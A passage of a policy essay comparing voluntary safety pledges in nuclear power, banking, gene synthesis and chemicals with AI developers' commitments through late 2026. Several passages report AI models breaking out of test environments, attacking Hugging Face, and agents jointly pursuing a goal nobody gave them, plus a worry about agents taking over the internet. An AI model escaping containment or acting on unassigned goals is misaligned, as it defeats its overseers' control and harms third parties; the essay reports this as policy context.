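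Each site then receives a grade from 1, the best, to 5. At a yearly conference, INPO's president gathers the utilities' chief executives in private and tells them every site's grade. A chief executive whose site got a 4 has to explain it on the spot. A 5 means a shutdown, but no site had received a 5 since the late 1980s. About 40% of sites got a 1, and only these are congratulated publicly at the conference dinner. INPO doesn't publish the other grades, which makes it easier for a utility to be frank with inspectors from other utilities.

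A bad grade from INPO costs a utility money, because its insurer sees the grades and charges safer sites less. The utilities jointly own this insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers plant damage and lost production. A utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight from somewhere else, and the insurer's board would quickly discuss withdrawing its cover. No utility has ever tried to leave. INPO can also suspend a member, but by 2007 it had never needed to.

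The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that can order a plant to close, backs INPO. The two meet four times a year, and INPO notifies the agency if it finds serious problems at a plant.

These pressures combined at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania. From December 1984 INPO's inspectors reported widespread safety problems there, including workers asleep on duty. INPO held extra inspections and meetings and sent several letters, but remained dissatisfied with the response. In 1987 the regulator ordered the plant to shut down. The owner, Philadelphia Electric, submitted a restart plan, but a panel of industry executives convened by INPO condemned it as seriously flawed. Several of the company's top executives lost their jobs in 1988, and other utilities began to take INPO much more seriously.

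### What did the work

Utility executives mostly credit peer pressure. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) quotes Michael Morris, chairman of American Electric Power, calling the involvement of chief executives "the key to the success of INPO". He said he always knew what was happening at his company's two nuclear reactors and was less clear about two of its coal-fired units. The comparison is useful because the same man ran both kinds of plant, but he was praising an institution that his own industry controls.

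The Peach Bottom case suggests that peer pressure alone wasn't enough. More than two years of criticism from INPO failed to fix the plant, and the managers left only after the regulator closed it. INPO's expert criticism still helped persuade the regulator to act and made a weak recovery plan hard to defend. The insurance tie probably explains why no member has left, since a utility without cover would struggle to keep operating, but peer inspection better explains why members improved after joining.

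INPO also doesn't lobby for nuclear power, so it has less reason to set a standard that its weakest member can easily meet. The Deepwater Horizon commission contrasts it with the American Petroleum Institute, which wrote the oil industry's safety standards while lobbying against costly regulation. Industry representatives told the commission that the resulting standards represented the "lowest common denominator", a level almost every operator could easily reach.

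Above all, the utilities hardly competed when they founded INPO. Most had a monopoly in their own territory, and state regulators generally let them recover reasonable costs from customers. A utility that spent more on safety didn't lose customers to one that spent less, so s, the rivalry loss, was close to zero. Each utility also depended on the others to avoid an accident that might close every plant. Rees named the standard history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*, after that dependence.

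Better practices also earned the owners money. INPO reports that the typical plant produced 63% of its maximum output in the early 1980s and more than 91% by 2007. Emergency shutdowns fell from six a year to none at most plants, and workers' radiation exposure fell by a factor of seven. These are INPO's own figures, with no group of similar plants outside INPO for comparison, and the regulator had also tightened its rules. Jeff Place of INPO says in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026) that the utilities' own teams deserve most of the credit.

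Full membership didn't prevent every failure. In 2002 workers found that corrosion had eaten deep into the steel reactor lid at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. INPO later called this a defining moment and recommended changes, which every American plant carried out.

Deregulation has since made some utilities compete, and INPO reports that they continue to share safety information. This suggests that cooperation can survive competition in an established institution backed by an insurer and a regulator, but it is much weaker evidence that competing firms would found such an institution.

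### Banks that share their loans

The Equator Principles spread among competing banks. In June 2003 ten banks, including Citigroup, Barclays and ABN AMRO, agreed on common rules for financing projects such as dams, mines and pipelines. Borrowers would have to assess and manage the harm to local people and the environment, using standards from the World Bank's private-sector lending arm. The rules initially covered projects costing at least $50 million, and the banks lowered that minimum to $10 million in 2006. Nearly 80 institutions had joined by 2013 and more than 100 by 2020. The members have claimed to cover over 70% of international project finance debt in emerging markets.

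Campaigners had put pressure on the banks, Citigroup in particular, over destructive projects. It also helped the pledge to spread that several banks usually share the loan for a large project, and the borrower has to satisfy all of them. If one of the lenders was a member, a non-member that wanted a share of the loan often had to accept the same conditions. Staying out therefore won a bank less business than it would have in an ordinary market, and each new member made it harder to arrange a loan without the conditions.

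Some financing remained outside the principles. China's largest state-owned banks never joined, although several smaller Chinese banks did. Companies could also raise money by selling bonds, which the principles did not cover. Membership did not always satisfy campaigners. Several members lent to the Dakota Access oil pipeline in the United States despite fierce opposition from the Standing Rock Sioux Tribe. In early 2024 Citigroup, a founder that had been a member for 20 years, left along with JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Wells Fargo.

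### Companies that make DNA

The International Gene Synthesis Consortium reached high coverage with far fewer members. Five companies that make DNA to order founded it in 2009 and agreed to check each ordered sequence against those of dangerous pathogens, and to check who the customers were. Because a few companies dominated the market, the consortium could soon claim about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity.

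Screening takes expert time and can delay an order. A supplier outside the consortium can avoid both and charge less, and as DNA gets cheaper, screening makes up more of the price. The last 20% matters disproportionately, because somebody who wants a dangerous sequence needs only one supplier that doesn't check. In this respect the consortium is like the register of banned users described earlier. Laboratories can also bypass suppliers altogether by using machines that make DNA in-house.

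Screening can fail even when suppliers do it. In 2024 Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt described a test in which they ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. A high coverage figure is therefore weak evidence that members screen well.

Customers could give the outsiders a reason to join. In 2024 the White House told researchers with federal funding to buy only from suppliers that screened orders, starting in spring 2025. Such a rule reduces sales for firms that hold out, but not for members. In May 2025, soon after the rule was due to start, a new administration ordered a rewrite. The banks and the DNA companies faced nothing as severe as losing their insurance, and neither pledge reached every firm.

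### The law behind AI pledges in late 2026

The US government has forced AI developers to change their plans without setting a target they could meet voluntarily. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the Trump administration restricted some frontier models in summer 2026 with few rules or explanations. Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials decided that it had capabilities like those that had led to the restrictions on Anthropic. Developers couldn't tell which promise, if any, would help them avoid the next restriction.

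The threat of a federal safety law is weaker still. In 2025 some politicians tried to block state AI regulation without replacing it with a national law. A developer that puts the chance of a demanding federal law well below the 44% in Dawson and Segerson's example has little reason to volunteer in order to prevent one.

California, New York and Illinois have gone further than Congress. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois has enacted SB 315. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover for breaking its rules on general-purpose models. The Act applies to any developer that offers such a model in the EU, so an American company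 can't avoid it by refusing to sign a voluntary commitment.

Once a law exists, firms can't prevent it by joining a pledge. But the law can make a pledge easier to join, because firms already have to take some of the same precautions, and it can make broken promises punishable. Under SB 53, for example, California can fine a developer that publishes a framework and then ignores it.

The developer still chooses much of what goes into the framework, which gives it a reason to promise less there than elsewhere. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, and argues that companies will write one document for the law and another "for real". A company can have honest reasons to keep its legal duties separate from its broader ambitions, but the state can hold Anthropic only to the legal duties. A $1 million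 fine is also tiny compared with the cost of delaying a major model.

On 3 September 2026, the lawmakers behind the three state laws called on developers to negotiate a joint framework for slowing frontier AI development, with outside verification (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*). They set no deadline and named no penalty for refusing, and they conceded that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act. Without a penalty, the appeal doesn't change a reluctant firm's incentives unless customers or employees take it up.

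A developer worried about competition may prefer a law to a voluntary pledge, because a law also binds competitors that would never sign. Theories of regulatory threat assume that companies have the opposite preference. Amodei has called for federal legislation and written that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. The threat of a law would do little to recruit a company that wants one, though it might still persuade rivals that oppose it.

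### Shared blame, insurance and investors

AI developers are harmed by each other's failures to some extent. OpenAI had trouble over GPT-5.6 because officials were alarmed about another company's models. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nolan reports that the incident caused alarm well beyond OpenAI. But a customer who loses faith in one developer can switch to another, which a household in a utility's territory could not do. An accident at one developer may therefore bring business to the others even if it damages the whole industry's reputation.

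None of the AI labs depends on an insurer that could stop it operating, as nuclear utilities do. Investors have at least as much reason to favour speed as caution. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), roughly 40% of the American stock market now depends on expectations about AI.

### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, employees of competing developers published the statement "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that every company faces pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and political tools for slowing automated AI development, but did not ask for a pause. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) gives 1,134 signatories on the first day, and Willison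 (2026) gives 1,324 a few days later.

The signatures came mostly from companies that were already sympathetic. In *Pacing the Frontier*, the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list on the first day and counted 533 people from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI, which later signed the Paris Call, supplied 76% of the names. Google and Meta, which didn't sign it, supplied 22%, although both employ far more people. Most Google and Meta staff don't build frontier models, so the gap in enthusiasm among AI researchers may be smaller than it appears.

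It is also unclear how hard the employees were pressing their employers. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Axios reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had helped shape the wording. In a statement quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI endorsed the aim and offered to help the government develop the tools. The signatories did not threaten to resign or stop work, so a company that ignored them would face no definite consequence.

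The letter may have mattered more for what the companies learned about one another. If they are in an assurance game, public support from senior people at four competitors should make each company more confident that the others would join a pledge. Axios calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which that confidence wouldn't be enough, and the signatories' request for government help fits that description better. But they asked for the ability to slow down later, which requires almost nothing of a company now, so their agreement is weak evidence of how many would accept an actual delay.

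### Job candidates as messengers

Job candidates can add to the pressure on a company by refusing to work there. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes how Anthropic uses this. Many of its recruits chose the company because of some responsible practice, and he asks each of them to give that reason to the firms they turned down. After a few candidates do this, he writes, those firms "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice.

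If he is right, skilled researchers could make precautions pay for themselves, as Zuckerberg expects customers to do. Researchers can judge precautions inside a company better than customers can, and developers compete hard for the few skilled researchers available.

The evidence, however, is one chief executive's account of his own company's success. Amodei names no rival and no particular practice, and a rival that becomes "much more interested" hasn't necessarily adopted anything. He has an obvious stake in the claim, because it supports Anthropic's argument that by building frontier models it makes the rest of the industry safer. He also admits that the method works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

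Mowshowitz raises a different doubt, which is that rivals may overestimate how much Anthropic's safety practices matter to recruits. A candidate who wants to fit in there has a reason to praise those practices whatever the real attraction was. Rivals might adopt them anyway, which would be good for safety, but they could drop them once they noticed that people were choosing on pay or the quality of the research. The evidence would be much stronger if it included a dated case in which a named competitor lost candidates over a practice, adopted it, and kept it when hiring became easier.

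## How growth can weaken a commitment

An organiser who cannot use laws, insurers or customers to put pressure on a reluctant firm can instead weaken the commitment's terms or check members' behaviour less closely. Firms then sign more readily, but each signature may mean less. The weaker terms also apply to the founders, and a pledge that nobody checks appeals most to firms with poor records.

### Softer terms

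The table compares three drafts of a pledge on outside testing in an invented industry. Coverage is the share of the industry's new models that members make, and depth is the number of days of testing that a draft adds to each of those models. Multiplying the two gives the average number of days added per new model across the industry.

| Draft | Coverage | Depth (extra days) | Coverage × depth |
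|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 30% | 20 | 6.0 |
| Compromise | 60% | 12 | 7.2 |
| Weak | 100% | 4 | 4.0 |

The compromise beats the strict draft because it doubles coverage and keeps more than half of the depth. The weak draft gives up too much depth for the coverage it adds. Its newcomers release 40% of the models and test each for 4 extra days, which raises the average by 1.6 days. But the firms that would have accepted 12 extra days now do only 4, which lowers the average by 4.8 days.

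Every day of testing on every model counts equally in this sum. If the first few days catch most faults, the weak draft is better than its total suggests. It is also worth testing each model much less in order to test them all if one untested model can undo everyone else's care, as with the whaling captains' catch limit.

In October 1994 the American Forest & Paper Association announced the Sustainable Forestry Initiative, a code it expected all its members to adopt. BuildingGreen's *Forest Products Industry Stretches for Sustainability* described the guidelines as a significant compromise. Even so, the code drove some companies out of the association, according to BuildingGreen's *AF&PA Loses Members Over Sustainable Forestry* (1996), while critics attacked it for lacking independent certification. Firms that find one pledge too demanding can also help write another, and the initiative competed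 with the Forest Stewardship Council, a certification scheme that the industry didn't control.

Larger rewards don't necessarily remove the trade-off. Coglianese and Nash studied voluntary environmental programmes run by governments and found that those offering the most relief from regulation tended to have the fewest members. Political pressure led agencies to attach harder entry conditions to bigger rewards.

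### Why careless firms want the label

Adverse selection happens when an offer appeals most to the participants its makers least want. A pledge is vulnerable to it when outsiders can't tell careful members from careless ones.

Suppose public suspicion costs a careful firm 2 a year and a careless firm 12, because the careless one faces more lawsuits and protests. Membership halves these costs, saving the careful firm 1 and the careless firm 6. The paperwork costs 3, so only the careless firm joins, and it changes nothing else about how it operates.

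Now suppose an outside inspector makes sure that members take the promised precautions. The careful firm already takes them, so joining still costs it 3. The careless firm would have to spend another 10 on precautions, for a total of 13. Because the label is now informative to customers, suppose it is worth 5 to the careful firm and 10 to the careless one. The careful firm gains 2 by joining, while the careless firm would lose 3 and so stays out.

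Inspection has protected the label, but the careless firm stays outside the pledge and carries on as before. The public gains most if the label is worth more than 13 to that firm, because the firm then joins and reforms. A poor record at entry is therefore not in itself a sign of failure. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) report that facilities with larger emissions were more likely to take part in the US Environmental Protection Agency's 33/50 programme of 1991–1995, and a programme can cut pollution only if polluters join it. The problem arises if firms relax their efforts once they have the label, which economists call moral hazard.

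### Responsible Care

The best-studied case is Responsible Care, which American chemical makers set up in 1989 after the Bhopal disaster. Every member of the Chemical Manufacturers Association, now the American Chemistry Council, had to adopt it. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no targets for cutting pollution. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), point out that a company could meet the requirement to reduce waste by using less office paper. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Members graded their own progress, and the association expelled nobody for falling short.

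King and Lenox followed 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They took data on each plant's toxic releases from a federal register and weighted the releases by danger, so that a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. Then they compared each plant with others of similar size in the same branch of the industry.

In 1990 members tended to be larger, better known and more dependent on chemicals than other firms. This fits Olson's argument that the firms with the most at stake will act for the rest. But members also tended to work in dirtier branches of the industry, and they polluted more than similar firms in the same branch. After that, members improved their emissions relative to comparable plants more slowly than non-members did.

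Growth in membership doesn't explain this result. The number of participating firms rose from 130 in 1990 to 160 in 1996, but King and Lenox found little evidence that the newcomers differed from the founders. Responsible Care is therefore good evidence that an unchecked pledge can attract polluters from the start.

### The programme or its members?

Companies were not randomly assigned to Responsible Care, so a difference between members and non-members may come from the kind of firm that joins. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, describe how this could bias the comparison in either direction. Firms that find pollution hard to cut may join to learn from others, which would make the programme look less effective than it is. But firms that were going to cut pollution anyway may also join for the credit, and the programme would then look more effective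 than it is.

King and Lenox tried to deal with the problem by comparing each firm with itself before and after it joined or left. The difference between members and non-members was then no longer statistically significant. But few firms changed status during the study, so this test could easily have missed a real effect. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger also distrust the production figures that King and Lenox used to estimate plant size in earlier years, because a plant whose output fell by 20% might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80.

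Their own solution was to look for something that pushes a company to join but has no direct effect on the plant under study. Suppose Dow faces pressure from regulators over a plant in New Jersey. Dow will have to clean up that plant anyway, so joining Responsible Care costs it less. Joining also enrols Dow's plant in Louisiana. If pollution at the Louisiana plant then changes, the programme is a more likely cause than Dow's general attitude to the environment.

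The published study, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), applies this method and a related one to 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001. It estimates that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the estimated increase offset between three and four years of that decline.

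The method fails if pressure in New Jersey affects pollution in Louisiana by some route other than the programme. Dow might copy the cleaner process there, which would hide any harm from the programme, or move its dirtiest production there, which would look like harm from the programme even if there were none. The estimate also changed before publication. The earlier draft, with 2,735 plants, found no average effect on pollution relative to plant size, and found a 7–9% rise in toxic air pollution only in some versions of the analysis. The published study puts the rise in pollution relative to size at 15.1%. Both versions, like King and Lenox's results, give good reason to doubt that the early programme cut members' pollution, but the claim that it increased pollution is less well supported.

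Another weakness in all these figures is that plants report their own releases. King and Lenox concede that members may have looked dirtier simply because they reported more carefully than other firms.

Members may have done better on safety than on pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, used a similar method on 2,963 plants over the same years and found that members' safety improved. The two results are compatible, because members may have worked hardest on the harm that the public would notice. An accident like Bhopal makes headlines, but a slow leak of toxic waste seldom does. So an evaluation that measures only one part of a pledge can miss what members did about the rest.

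### Early and late joiners

The threshold model gives a reason to expect less of firms that join late. A firm with a threshold of 0 signs because it supports the pledge's purpose, while a firm with a threshold of 5 signs because five competitors have and may care only about not being left out.

American electric utilities behaved roughly in this way. Delmas and Montes Sancho (2010) studied Climate Challenge, a voluntary programme for reducing greenhouse gases that the US Department of Energy and the utilities' representatives ran from 1995 to 2000. Utilities that joined late were more likely than early joiners to cooperate only symbolically rather than in substance. Delmas and Montes Sancho attribute this difference to the pressures on each group, not to the passage of time.

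Investors show a similar pattern. *Can investor coalitions regulate corporate climate action* (Hastreiter, 2024) cites research on Climate Action 100+, a group of investors that presses large companies to cut emissions. Early members voted for more climate proposals at shareholder meetings than late joiners or investors outside the group. The same research found no sign that members had moved their own money out of polluting companies, and Hastreiter warns that none of it establishes cause and effect. Early members may have already voted this way before the group existed.

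The chemical industry is an exception, since its later members resembled its founders. One reason may be that the association enrolled its entire membership at once. The founders therefore included companies that would have held back from an optional pledge.

The early members' work still counts when a half-hearted latecomer joins. If three developers test their models thoroughly and three more sign without changing anything, the average effort per member halves but the amount of testing stays the same. The commitment weakens later if customers stop trusting the label or the early members see no reason to keep testing thoroughly. Lenox's *The Role of Private Decentralized Institutions in Sustaining Industry Self-Regulation* describes how free riding may then drive members out until the programme collapses.

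Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, suggests that Responsible Care survived because large companies such as Dow and DuPont had so much to lose from a bad industry reputation that they put up with the laggards. He also describes "loners", clean firms that cut pollution on their own and stay out, in some cases because joining a group of heavier polluters could damage their reputations.

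### Does the power to expel change who joins?

Lenox and Jennifer Nash compared four trade associations' programmes, using data on more than 4,000 American firms in the chemical, textile, and pulp and paper industries. Dirtier firms tended to join at least one of the programmes, while cleaner firms tended to join another. Lenox reports that the programmes that avoided attracting polluters had a history of expelling members, while the less successful ones did not.

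He presents the link to expulsion as speculation. Four programmes can hardly support a stronger claim, and the associations differed in other ways that could explain who joined. Nash, in *Industry Codes of Practice*, describes how the National Association of Chemical Distributors became one of the strictest associations. In 1992 it suspended several companies that missed the first deadline for assessing themselves, all of which later complied and rejoined. It terminated three memberships in 1995 because the companies refused to send their environmental policies to an outside verifier, and another nine after it introduced compulsory inspections in 1998.

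The distributors had a commercial reason to be strict. Responsible Care required chemical makers to check the firms that distributed their products, so a distributor might face a separate audit from every supplier. A single inspection that all suppliers trusted would save it time and help it keep their business. The association could withstand losing a few members because the others valued membership. An association whose members mainly want lobbying risks more by expelling a company that pays large dues.

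Expulsion also has to punish the conduct that the commitment is meant to change. The UN Global Compact, launched in 2000, asks companies to follow principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption. It removes companies that stop submitting progress reports, but it doesn't verify what the reports claim. In *"Bluewashing" the Firm?* (2015), Daniel Berliner and Aseem Prakash compared American companies that had joined with others that hadn't. Members did worse on the measures of human rights and environmental performance that cost the most to improve, and did better only on more superficial ones. This study faces the selection problem too, since companies under attack over their records have more to gain from a UN label. But if members can keep their place by filing reports, the threat of removal gives them no reason to improve their conduct.

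### What a weak pledge can become

Defenders of broad, modest pledges say that they can be tightened once everybody has joined, as Responsible Care was. In 1996 the association gave members until the end of 1999 to adopt every practice, and in 1998 it began requiring each company to publish at least one goal and report its progress. When Lenox presented further research on the programme in 2002, an industry representative replied that the old codes had been replaced by a modern management system and a compulsory security programme that outsiders would verify (Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002)). In 2005 the programme began requiring all participants to get independent certification, which *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* calls a major structural change.

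It took 16 years to get there, and the benefits are less clear than the new rules. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King writes that members became more likely to have management systems that reduce toxic waste. He cites a federal report that credits his research with Lenox for helping the programme to improve, so he has a stake in saying that it did, though he had been one of its main critics. Having a management system also doesn't show how much waste a member cut.

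A second defence is that good practices spread beyond the members. King and Lenox found that after 1990 the rest of the chemical industry began to improve faster, while members continued to improve at their earlier pace. They suggest that the programme may have drawn attention to non-members. If so, comparing the two groups makes the programme look less effective than it was, because it helped non-members improve too. But Lenox told the Duke Chronicle that the industry was cleaning up mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production, both of which would have affected non-members even without the programme.

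The evidence for spread along the supply chain is firmer. Nash describes interviews at 16 medium-sized chemical companies in the programme, some of which said it had barely changed what they did, while others called it a new way of thinking. Yet all 16 had set up audits of the carriers that moved their chemicals, and a handful had dropped distributors that fell short. A company may find it easier to be strict with its suppliers than with itself. By 2000, chemical industries in 45 countries had also adopted versions of the programme, and Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop add that other industries copied its form. These adoptions are weak evidence about pollution, because an industry that copies the programme's form may also copy its lack of checks.

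The claim that voluntary pledges make later laws easier to pass has the least support here. A pledge can give lawmakers tested wording and show that companies can meet its demands. Some AI developers published safety frameworks voluntarily before California's SB 53 required them to, but this doesn't prove that the pledges caused the law. Nash thinks that industry codes serve mainly to deflect regulation. A weak pledge with many signatories would suit that purpose well.

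### Limiting dilution

Under an entry test, a firm must show evidence of good conduct before it can use the label. The test's value depends largely on what the inspectors check. When Nash wrote, the chemical makers' optional review could confirm that a company had a plan for transport accidents, but not that the plan worked. A group of manufacturers paid for a tougher inspection of distributors that handled especially dangerous chemicals, and it recorded how workers actually unloaded the trucks. AI developers could likewise ask to see the results of a new member's safety tests, not just its testing policy.

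Publishing companies' performance makes it harder for poor performers to hide behind the label. The chemical association moved towards this slowly. At first only a hired consultant knew how each company was doing. From 1996 a committee of the board could see which companies were lagging, and in 2000 the association decided to rank its 191 members on parts of their performance and share the list with them but not the public. Some companies reportedly resigned under the pressure, so even private rankings may push out firms that an association is unwilling to expel. King and Lenox could judge the programme only because a federal law made plants report their emissions. Outside groups have begun to score AI companies on their promises, but with much less data.

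Expulsion works best when the rules state in advance which failures lead to it and someone other than the accused firm's rivals decides whether one has occurred. Expelling a member does more damage to a commitment in a small industry. If six developers make a pledge and expel one of their number, the pledge may lose a quarter of its coverage or more, and the members know it. A suspension that ends when the firm passes a new inspection is easier to carry out. The distributors' association gave companies with poor systems a year to fix them and made them pay for the second inspection.

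Tiers let an organiser keep a strict version without turning reluctant firms away. In the table of drafts, 30% of the industry would accept 20 days of extra testing, another 30% would accept 12, and the rest would accept 4. If each group signs the strictest version it will accept, the average is 11.2 days per model, compared with 7.2 for the best single version. The American Textile Manufacturers Institute used a simple form of tiering. Its environmental code was optional, and about a third of members adopted it, mostly firms that supplied brands such as Levi's and The Gap, which had their own codes.

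Those customers gave the textile firms a reason to choose the harder option. Without such a reward, a developer in the 20-day tier can move down to the 4-day tier, save 16 days on every release and still call itself a signatory. A tiered pledge therefore needs a different name for each tier and a public list of the firms in each.

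## Which AI developers have signed what since 2023

Since 2023, AI developers have chosen among separate pledges, and governments hosted most of the signings. Nobody has offered developers a single pledge with several tiers. The table lists the main pledges. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry association rather than a pledge, but developers join it voluntarily to work together on safety.

| Commitment | Signatories | Notable absences | Most demanding promise |
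|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | 7: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI. Eight more joined in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024 | xAI, Mistral, Chinese developers | Test new models for dangerous abilities, with outside help |
| Frontier Model Forum, July 2023 | 4: Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024 | xAI, Chinese developers | Share information about risks with competitors |
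| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, May 2024 | 16, including the seven above, xAI, Mistral and China's Zhipu. 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia joined later | DeepSeek, Alibaba | Don't develop or deploy a model whose risks the company can't keep below its own limits |
| US government testing agreements, August 2024 | 2: Anthropic, OpenAI. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026 | Meta | Give government testers access to models |
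| Chinese AI industry alliance's safety commitments, December 2024 | 17, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent | Western developers | Test models for severe risks |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, July 2025 | 26 by early August, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter | Meta, leading Chinese developers | Assess and reduce severe risks, and report serious incidents to the EU |
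| White House Accord, 29 September 2026 | 6: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Microsoft, Amazon | Submit safety controls to an outside auditor and a board committee |
| Paris Call, 9 November 2026 | 10: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI, Synthesia | Google, Meta, xAI, Amazon | Be able to shut down models, even during training |

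The number of companies signed up to the White House commitments more than doubled between July and September 2023. The scope also changed, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The July text covered only models more powerful than any then on the market. The September text covered any model more powerful than the signatory's own best one, so it could bind a company that trailed the leaders. Apple was the last to sign, in 2024 (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment*, 2024). It had already launched its own AI product, so it may have joined because the promises had become relevant to its business rather than because 15 other companies had made them.

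The EU code is voluntary, but the AI Act binds developers whether or not they sign. The code gives signatories an accepted way to show that they comply. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and included measures that went beyond the Act. xAI has to show by other means that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright.

Companies that are holdouts from one pledge often turn up in another:

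| Developer | White House 2023–24 | Seoul | EU code | Accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| xAI | No | Yes | Part | Yes | No |
| Mistral | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
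| DeepSeek | No | No | No | No | No |

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the White House meeting that produced the Accord but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Six weeks later Microsoft signed the Paris Call, while Google and Meta signed the Accord but not the Paris Call. A company's absence from one list is therefore weak evidence that it opposes safety pledges in general. Who hosts and who else attends may matter as much as how demanding the pledge is.

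### Ten signatories or seven?

Ten companies signed the Paris Call, along with six governments and four civil society groups, according to the list from the Prime Minister of Canada. Some reports give the number of companies as seven, which is how many had executives taking part in the meeting, in person or by video, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026).

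The official lists don't fully match. The version that Government.nl, the Dutch government's site, published a day later lists nine governments, including Japan and the United Kingdom, but only nine companies. It omits Sakana AI, a Japanese developer, without explanation. The wording also differs. In the Canadian version, the participants agree on the urgency of results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch version and the one in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) add verification.

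### Commit, acknowledge, recognise

The White House Accord is worded more firmly than news summaries may suggest. Infosecurity Magazine paraphrases several of the duties with the word "should", which makes them sound like advice. In the wording reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the duties begin with verbs such as "implement", "empower" and "designate", and the companies add that "each of our companies are committed to doing this".

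The six companies committed to the Accord, but it specifies no common auditor or single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. A company could therefore meet its commitment with either a strict or a lenient auditor. The signatories will meet regularly to work out shared standards, which may narrow that choice.

In the Accord's most ambitious wording, each company promises to "ensure" that its models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". This commits the companies to a result rather than an effort. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed incidents in which their models reached beyond a test environment, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee that it won't happen again. A company that breaks the promise can plausibly say that it did its best, so the clause may change less than its wording suggests.

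The Paris Call uses stronger verbs in some clauses than in others. Developers "commit to disclose model capabilities, limitations, and known risks", but they only "acknowledge" the danger of people removing a model's safeguards and "recognize" that a company's internal rules must require continuous risk management. On incidents, the opening sentence says signatories are "committed to information sharing", but further down they recognise the value of better reporting and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help", which could require no more than discussion.

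One strongly worded clause commits signatories to strict compliance with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". It requires nothing in countries without such standards, and where standards are demanding, it adds a public promise to duties that the law may already impose. Stanciuc notes that the Call sets no shared limits on risk, and reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks it is too weak.

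### Recruiting for a slowdown in September 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei (2026) asked the whole industry to slow down for two reasons. The first was that AI had begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI, which could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. The second was that in the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, many AI agents had worked together on a goal that nobody had given them. He worried that in 6–12 months a similar group of agents might be able to take over much of the internet.

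He also said he hadn't supported a pause in 2023 because models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own, so researchers would have learned little from the extra time. By 2026 they had plenty to study, and he thought one or two more years before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. He used "pacing" to mean giving companies time to make models safe and outsiders time to confirm it, not halting training.

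The plan has three steps, and each needs more participants than the one before:

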